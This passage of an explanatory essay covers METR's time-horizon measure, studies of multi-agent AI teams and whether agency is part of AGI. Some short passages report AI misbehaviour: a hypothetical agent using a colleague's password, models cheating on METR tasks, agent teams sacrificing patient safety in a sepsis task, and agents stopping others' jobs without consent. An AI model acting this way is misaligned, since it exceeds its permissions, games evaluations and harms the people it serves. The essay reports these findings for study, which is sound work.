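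Vague instructions make the distinction less clear. If the programmer asks for a "more reliable" checkout, the agent has to decide whether that means fewer crashes, faster payments or better error messages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity covers both interpreting underspecified objectives like this and generating new goals without limit. It would be better to separate the two, because agents interpret vague requests every day, whereas an agent that decided by itself that the shop should stop offering discounts would be setting a new goal.

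An agent can act without permission even if it has no goals of its own. For example, if a programmer asks an agent for a working checkout page, the agent might use a colleague's password to produce one. It would still be pursuing only the programmer's goal, but by a forbidden method, and stating the goal more clearly might not prevent this.

### METR's time horizon

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that researchers could estimate the complexity of an agent's goals from the length of comparable human tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes half the time.

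To find out how long tasks take, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, scores the results automatically and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can take this form:

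p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

- p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time that a person needs for the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- b is the steepness of the curve, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR finds the 80% horizon by taking the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

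The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can work alone for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's latest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This presumably means with a 50% success rate, which METR normally uses for its headline figures. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

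Older models had much shorter horizons at 80% than at 50%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. If the newest models have similar ratios, a 40-hour week at 50% corresponds to roughly seven to nine hours at 80%, or about one working day. This is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, but METR does say the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

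### Why 50% and 80% are so far apart

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steep the curve is. GPT-5's two horizons imply a steepness, b, of about 0.8, which is quite shallow. If b were 2, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 69 minutes instead of 25, with the same 50% horizon.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't repair. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. If every extra minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5, which succeeded half of the time on tasks that take people 137 minutes, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes. It actually reached 80% only on tasks much shorter than that, so accumulating mistakes can explain only part of the gap between the two task lengths.

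Another part comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% overall success rate can therefore include many tasks that the agent has almost no chance of completing. The agent reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks, because fewer of them are nearly impossible for it.

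The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An AI can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in reliability can shift the horizon by many minutes.

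The success rate a user needs depends on how easily they can check the work. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes, so a 50% success rate may be good enough. A hospital that can't check each result would want a rate closer to 99%. If GPT-5's curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

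### How reliable are the figures?

Estimates for recent models are much less precise than the early ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. By May 2026 it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

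Cheating adds further uncertainty, because METR has to decide how to score the runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on that choice.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

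A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tests. These tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people who attempt them know as little about the background as a new employee would. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from converting other benchmark scores into time horizons, as Naam's estimates do, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way alone.

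METR's November update included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent repairing a checkout page can find out within seconds whether its fix works, but one designing a test has to judge for itself what is worth measuring.

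## How do agents work together, and when does it help?

An agent that can't judge its own work might do better if another agent checks it. Several agents can also split a large job or try different approaches at the same time. Some writers use "agentic AI" to mean this kind of teamwork.

### One agent or several?

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use "agentic AI" only for coordinated teams of specialised agents that break down a goal, divide the work and keep a persistent memory. They define an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to complete a well-defined task, such as sorting email. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of a 2026 report by its expert group, calls the two terms closely related but not interchangeable. It says agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives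 over long periods with minimal human supervision.

Many other authors, including Flehmig and colleagues, call a single system agentic. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings in one definition, which begins with "an autonomous artificial entity" and then describes a group of agents under a central orchestrator.

The narrower usage draws attention to problems that a lone agent can't have, such as two agents undoing each other's work. Sapkota and colleagues also hope it will stop developers from building an elaborate team for a simple job. But this usage ties the number of agents to how independently they work, although one can vary without the other. A single agent that spent a week on a research project without supervision would not count as agentic AI, while a pair of closely supervised agents sorting a mailbox might.

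The broader usage seems better. It treats "agentic" as a matter of degree and leaves the number of agents as a separate question. Its drawback is that a company that says it uses agentic AI could mean one agent or a hundred, but this is a small loss because "multi-agent system" has meant a team of agents since long before language models.

Nine copies of the same model are nine agents because each has its own context. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams whose agents couldn't see each other's reasoning and exchanged information only through messages and shared files. A model that criticises its own draft is still one agent, because the criticism and the draft are in the same context.

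### How a team divides a job

Suppose the shop gives the crashing checkout page to a team of three agents: a coder, a tester, and a lead that acts as the orchestrator.

1. The lead splits the task into repairing the crash and finding everything else that uses the same price calculation.
2. It assigns roles, giving the repair to the coder and the search to the tester. The harness lets the coder edit files, while the tester can only read them and run tests.
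3. It passes on the context by sending both agents the bug report and the name of the faulty file. Anything it forgets to mention is lost to them.
4. The tester finds that the invoice page relies on the old behaviour and records this in a shared file, which serves as the team's memory.
5. When the coder has a correction, the tester checks it and sends it back if the invoice page fails.
6. The lead merges the correction and any new tests into one proposed change for the programmer.

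The single agent in the earlier example found the invoice problem only after breaking the page. The team might find it sooner, because the tester searches while the coder works. But if the coder never reads the tester's note, the team will make the same mistake and then have to exchange messages to sort it out. Those messages could easily take more effort than such a small repair.

The three agents could also work without a lead, each suggesting a cause and discussing the suggestions until they agreed. Every agent would hear about a discovery directly, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly as agents are added. Three agents form three pairs and nine form 36, whereas an orchestrator with eight helpers needs only eight connections. The agents need the least coordination when they all attempt the repair independently and a program collects the results, but they may all waste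 time on the same wrong idea.

Two published standards make it easier to connect these parts. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an AI system connects to tools and data sources. If the shop offered its test program through the protocol, any compatible agent could run the tests. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents communicate with each other, including agents from different vendors. According to Sapkota and colleagues, its design principles include secure interactions by default and support for long-running tasks. The shop's lead could use it to ask a payment company's agent whether the crash had left any customers charged twice. Neither protocol determines how to divide the work or whether an answer is right.

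### Which tasks gain from a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams had up to four agents. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and overall limit on steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates on five of the tests:

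| Test | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis gained most from multiple agents because it splits naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look into its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent searched the sources one at a time, and its research lacked breadth and depth.

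By contrast, crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team with an orchestrator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could already see both. Their discussion used up steps they needed for planning. A hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some conversation between helpers, did best of the four on this test but scored only 35%.

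Every team arrangement did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software bugs. Each model attempted only 20 bugs, so the drop from 52% to 51% is about a third of a bug per model, and the independent agents' drop is only about one and a half bugs. These differences are too small to prove that teams are worse at repairs, but they give no reason to expect a team to be better at fixing the checkout page.

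Kim and colleagues conclude from all six tests that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since peers did better there than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The researchers' full statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back to test it. It explains 37% of the variation in success rates, but a much simpler version, based on the AI model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%. Detailed measurements of how agents coordinated therefore add very little to predictions of their success.

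The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, not the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

### When agents share what they find

The independent agents in this experiment were also at a disadvantage because the program that collected their answers just joined them together. Extra attempts would have been more useful if the program could have picked the best answer and discarded the rest. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made this fairer comparison in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, testing the best of several independent attempts against a team of the same size. The team's members had no assigned roles and posted their discoveries in a shared folder.

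On ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, a team of agents solved as many games as four times as many agents working independently. With 33 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team solved 8.0% of the public games, while the independent agents solved 4.6%. In a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, four agents that shared their findings scored 0.922, beating the previous record of 0.894, while the best of four independent agents scored 0.893. Another team of four shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for independent agents and 2,461 for the best human entry.

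Sharing helps here because one agent's breakthrough gives the others a better starting point. Each task's clear measure of progress also helps, because it lets an agent tell whether another agent's idea is worth copying. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when there is no such measure or when computing power is limited.

Sharing information can also lead every agent to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one that could finish six jobs in a round and one that could finish two. The agents could complete eight jobs by using both services, but they had identical information and couldn't see each other's choices. After learning that the larger service was working, all nine Claude Haiku agents chose it in all 24 trials, so they completed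 only six jobs.

They would have done better by choosing partly at random. If each agent independently picked the larger service with probability 0.81, the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Assigning seven agents to one service and two to the other would guarantee eight. Copies of one model are especially likely to need assigned roles, because the same evidence tends to lead them to the same decision.

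### A thousand agents on one proof

Some of the largest teams of agents have worked on mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the programming language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

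Dozens of agents took part, and their early attempts failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University, solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite each other's work.

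*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The first run had produced about 6 billion tokens, the word fragments models write in. The second used a third as many, or roughly 2 million per agent, and its proof was a seventh as long.

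This wasn't a clean test of whether a larger team is better, because the agents ran on a newer model and people gave them 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first run. Martin calls it a "toy experiment", but it does show that a very large team can stay organised with general-purpose tools on suitable work.

Formal mathematics suits a team of agents unusually well. A long proof splits into thousands of pieces, and Lean rejects any piece with a faulty step, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed through the others' work. The 45% rule is little help with a project of this size, because Kim and colleagues tested short tasks with a fixed budget. The difficulty here was keeping a huge number of steps going and consistent with each other.

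### Why teams fail

Few other jobs have a checker as strict as Lean. Cemri and colleagues studied why teams of language-model agents fail and in 2025 identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. In the checkout team, these might mean that the lead assigned nobody to run the tests, that the coder ignored the tester's note, or that the lead submitted a fix it had never seen work.

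Srinivasan and colleagues investigated a failure that is harder to spot by looking at any one agent's work. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. One version of the experiment used a single agent, while the other used a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

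No agent or team could meet both the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost target. Agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings, and teams gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

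More capable models don't always have a larger gap. In a task that involved recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice that it missed patients, and when they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it,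 the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence for the explanation. However, another AI labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. The explanation also held up less well on the news task, where Opus 4.7 was the only model for which these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

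Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked better. Adding a safety document written by the manager improved results further. Teams with both caught 32 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams and did slightly better than single agents. The document didn't make agents test more often, so it probably made their decisions more cautious.

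A hospital with a fixed budget might prefer the team's cheaper program, and the study can't show which balance is right. The hospital should worry more that a team could deliver a program without any agent having checked how many patients the program missed.

### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis team at least had shared goals. When each person has their own agent, the agents may want different things from the same calendar or budget. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each agent served one person and could message the others. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings. The table gives results for three of them, as a share of the best possible outcome:

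| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 70% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The coordinator honoured an individual user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the team did.

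The causes differed by setting. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. The personal assistants had trouble with timing. For 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, the finalising agent had been sent the request beforehand, but the request had entered its context for only 47% to 67%.

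A remedy that helped in one setting could do little in another. With the computing budget, a lead agent that ranked everyone's jobs by value got better results than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But with the personal assistants, letting only a lead agent finalise orders was hardly better than rerunning the failed attempts. A software check that made the agent read its messages first worked much better, rescuing 73% of failed Opus 5 runs compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

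At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other, successfully booking 81% of urgent patients instead of about 70%. They didn't depend on messages for information because they could still read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions helped more than blocking messages, raising success to 95% when all agents were required to book a same-day visit and act on what they heard from relatives. The coordinator reached 84%, but without the extra instructions.

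These results favour a single coordinator when everyone is willing to share their requests with it, as patients at one clinic might well be. Two companies negotiating a price would not be, so each needs its own agent. People in that position can't rely on a shared coordinator, so they need rules that their agents must follow.

### Cost and control

A team can use more tokens per success than a single agent even when it succeeds more often. Kim and colleagues found that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, depending on the arrangement. Teams with an orchestrator used nearly four times as many on average. If that average applies to financial analysis, where these teams succeeded 1.8 times as often, they used about twice as many tokens per success. In Minecraft, where they succeeded half as often, they would have used nearly eight times as many.

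*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. The total still rose as teams grew, and the customer pays for the total, so a team of eight costs more than a smaller one. Agents that serve different people can also use many tokens. Running 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or about 46 million per scenario.

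A team of agents is most likely to be worth the money when a job is too large for one agent, its parts are fairly independent, and each part is easy to check. The checkout repair is too small, and its steps depend too much on each other. Searching the shop's entire code for similar errors would suit a team much better, because each agent could take different files and use a test to prove that any fault it found was real.

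People still set the goals in all of these experiments, and they usually assigned at least some of the roles. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes the same division in offices, with people setting the strategy and Claude carrying out the work. Agents have more freedom over how to reach a goal. The manager agent in the sepsis study split the program into eight parts, and the lead agent in the second Fermat run divided work among 999 helpers. Park and colleagues assigned no roles, but they chose the problems and the scores that counted as success.

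## Does agentic AI build on AGI, or is it a separate property?

A common view is that agentic AI extends AGI: a machine first acquires general ability, then learns to act on its own and work with other machines. Other writers treat agents as a stage on the way to AGI, as separate from it, or as part of what general intelligence means. Much of the disagreement arises because "agentic" can mean either the ability to plan and act or the freedom people give a system to use that ability.

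### General ability first

Morris and colleagues supply the best argument for this order, although they don't hold the view themselves. They argue that greater ability unlocks greater autonomy. A system that works unsupervised has to cope with most of what might come up, understand what people want, and know when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues therefore estimate how capable a system must be before people are likely to use it successfully in each role:

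| Role of the AI | Example | Ability that probably makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| Consultant | summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| Collaborator | training a chess player | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| Expert | leading work on a scientific problem | Expert AGI |
| Agent | acting as a fully autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

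By this reckoning, fully autonomous agents become practical only once machines outperform 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks.

AGI came before language-model agents only on the weakest definition, which counts the early chatbots as AGI, and even those chatbots came after the software agents of the 1990s. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model set itself subtasks and use tools, appeared in March 2023 and ran on GPT-4, which scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI. By 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% on the same test, programmers were giving entire bug fixes to coding agents.

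Morris and colleagues could reply that none of these systems is an agent in their sense. Their top level of autonomy implies that a system acts as people would want without continuous oversight and consults them when necessary. They would probably class a coding agent as a collaborator or an expert. That defence works, but it limits the claim to full autonomy and excludes the systems that people sell as agentic AI.

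General ability makes agents more useful. AutoGPT had roughly the same loop as a current agent, but it often repeated steps without making progress. Recent models succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a person about a week. Harnesses have improved too, but a better loop would not have been enough for a model that couldn't identify why its last step had failed.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes a more careful version of the claim, describing large groups of AGI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Human organisations need layers of management because people can exchange only so much information, but an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly. Even if single systems stopped improving at about the human level, cheaper computing would let companies run millions of them.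 This argument is about what teams could achieve after AGI, and it gives no reason to think that AI agents can't work in teams before then.

### Agents as a stage on the way

OpenAI's scale of AI progress places agents before AGI. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company tracked its progress through five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Agents can take actions for a user, innovators can help invent things, and an AI at the top level can do the work of an entire organisation.

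The best reason to expect agents before AGI is that models can learn things by acting that they don't learn by reading. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods of training and running models won't be enough for human-level AGI. They list several missing ingredients, including continual learning and training in interactive environments, where current models still struggle to make robust decisions. Developers may also run short of high-quality text later this decade, and agents can produce new training data by trying things and recording the results. If this is right, agents are a means of building AGI as well as a milestone.

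Systems also haven't climbed one rung at a time, as a ladder implies they would, so a single level can't describe their uneven abilities. In 2026, a thousand Claude agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in little more than a day, which resembles the work of an organisation. Yet no model fully met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of its office tasks.

Other scales make independence from people the highest level. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) proposes three levels. The first, "embryonic" AGI, describes the best systems of the time. Systems at the second level can replace people at many tasks, but people still have to put effort into creating them. The highest level, "ultimate" AGI, is supposed to remove the need for that effort.

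Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace such descriptions with measurements. (Nikolai Kardashev was an astronomer who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use.) The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten properties, including autonomy, generality, planning and coordination, and sets minimum scores for most levels:

| Level | Description | Minimum autonomy | Minimum generality |
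|---|---|---|---|
| AAI-0 | fixed automation | 0.95, on scripted work | none stated |
| AAI-1 | language-model agent, such as AutoGPT | 0.5, on limited tasks | none stated |
| AAI-2 | self-improving AI | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| AAI-3 | "baby AGI" | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AAI-4 | full AGI | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The autonomy requirement drops sharply after the lowest level because of how Chojecki measures it. The score depends on how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 100, a payroll script that makes no choices but runs 95 steps unattended scores 0.95, while an agent that needs help after 50 steps scores 0.5, before any rescaling. A few weeks later, Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, described AAI-0 as systems that need human oversight at every step. With this description, the autonomy requirement rises steadily across the levels, but it contradicts the earlier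 definition.

Chojecki also makes teamwork a condition of full AGI, which reverses the idea that collaboration comes afterwards. The coordination score is the share of the remaining room for improvement that a system gains by working as a team:

(best team score − solo score) ÷ (1 − solo score)

Full AGI requires the gain from teamwork to be at least 0.7 of the largest gain possible. A system that scores 0.5 alone and 0.9 as a team gets 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and passes. One that scores 0.95 alone and 0.96 as a team gets 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2, and fails, even though it scores higher alone than the first does as a team. A definition of AGI shouldn't penalise a system for performing well alone.

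### Two separate scales

Morris and colleagues' own view is that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also rate the two separately. Real systems fill all four combinations:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Grammarly suggests corrections, and the writer decides whether to accept them | a Waymo car drives itself through traffic but can do nothing except drive |
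| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5 handles many kinds of language task but waits for a person to start each one | GPT-6 Astra, as an agent, attempted Epoch AI's research, design and data tasks without human help |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate some pairs of systems as equal in autonomy but not generality, or the reverse. They give AlphaGo the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but place it two levels lower on generality. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 as equal to Claude in generality but less autonomous.

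The four systems were hand-picked, so although they show that generality and autonomy can vary separately, they don't show that the two are unrelated. Separate properties can still be correlated, as height and weight are, and Morris and colleagues say that levels of autonomy are correlated with levels of AGI.

People can also choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. Morris and colleagues compare this with driving. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need to practise, examiners will need to see candidates drive, and some people will drive for pleasure. A driver might also take over when bad weather blocks the sensors. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and allow it only to give advice.

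Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of four dimensions of agency, separate from autonomy. By their definition, a chatbot that mastered more subjects would become more agentic even if it still acted only when asked.

### Is acting part of intelligence?

People explore, make plans, and work out what they should be trying to achieve. If AGI means matching human abilities, it is hard to justify leaving these out. Legg and Hutter's formula includes them because it measures how well an agent achieves goals by acting. ARC Prize's games test them directly, since players must discover the rules and what counts as winning. A system can reason well about the evidence it receives but be poor at finding its own, as Inkling 2 Small was.

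Burnell and colleagues include many of the skills an agent needs in their ten faculties. Executive functions include planning and holding back unsuitable responses. Generation covers how well a system carries out actions, such as controlling a computer and using tools, but not how well it chooses them. Learning includes learning from the consequences of one's actions. Memory includes remembering to do something at the right moment. An agent that was bad at this might plan to rerun a test after a repair and then forget.

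Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. They call its tendency to take risks and its alignment with human values "propensities". They want researchers to measure these but don't include them in the cognitive profile. Morris and colleagues make a related distinction when they say that whether a system counts as AGI should depend on its potential, not on whether anyone has deployed it.

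These distinctions resolve most of the disagreement over whether agency is part of AGI. Any definition based on human abilities should include the ability to plan, explore and act, but not permission to act without approval, because a company can withdraw that permission without making the system less intelligent.

Whether an AGI needs goals of its own is harder to settle, because choosing one's own goals, as people do, might also count as an ability. But an accountant who works only on her clients' problems is no less intelligent for it. She does need to be able to work out what a client wants and divide it into steps. A definition of AGI can require the same ability of a machine without requiring it to have goals of its own.

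### Could a general system only answer questions?

Several researchers have proposed very capable AI that isn't a general-purpose agent, mostly for safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems that each do a limited task. One might design circuits, another might translate, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Some services could act on their own within their tasks, but no single agent would pursue broad goals across all of them.

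Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would report their uncertainty. For example, a doctor could ask how likely a drug was to damage a patient's liver, but the system would have no goal of curing the patient.

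Whether such a system could count as AGI depends on the definition:

| Definition | Could a system that only answers questions qualify? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' grid | yes, if it can also learn new skills and knows when to ask for help |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | largely, because autonomy isn't one of the abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | doubtful, because they include computer control and tool use |
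| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | no, unless its answers count as actions in an environment |
| ARC Prize's efficient learning | no, because people can learn by exploring |
| OpenAI's Charter | no, because it requires a high degree of autonomy |

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs wouldn't stay passive for long, partly for economic reasons. If a person must read and approve every recommendation, that person becomes the slowest part of the process, and a competitor who removes that step will be faster and cheaper. Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure, observing that human feedback is slow and expensive both in training and in later oversight.

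Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which line of thought to continue will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. For example, the coding agent detects that its repair broke the invoice page by running tests, while a chatbot has to wait for someone to report the problem.

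Turning a question-answering system into an agent would also be easy. A user or a short program could ask which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The harnesses developers have built for language models work almost exactly this way.

Developments over the past few years fit Branwen's prediction well, but an incentive to build agents doesn't make general AI without agency impossible. A law or a cautious developer could restrict a system to answering questions, though this would sacrifice some speed and money. It would be much harder to stop other people from adding the loop that would make it an agent, especially if they could download the model.

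### Model, system or group?

If a harness can turn a model into an agent, then agency belongs to the model and harness together. The same may be true of general ability, since GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that preserved its reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system partly because developers are secretive. They also doubt that the parts can always be separated. A mind can have distinct parts, since the human brain has specialised systems too.

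Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing a whole system, including its tools, can make it harder to isolate the ability a test is meant to measure. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. For this reason, researchers usually restrict such aids when they test people. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow, and say that the human comparison group should at least have the same ones.

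Testing the whole system is the better choice for deciding whether something is AGI, because nobody uses a model without any software around it. But the result applies only to the combination of model and software that was tested. GPT-6 Astra may pass a test with one harness that it would fail in another product, so an announcement that names only the model leaves out part of what the testers measured.

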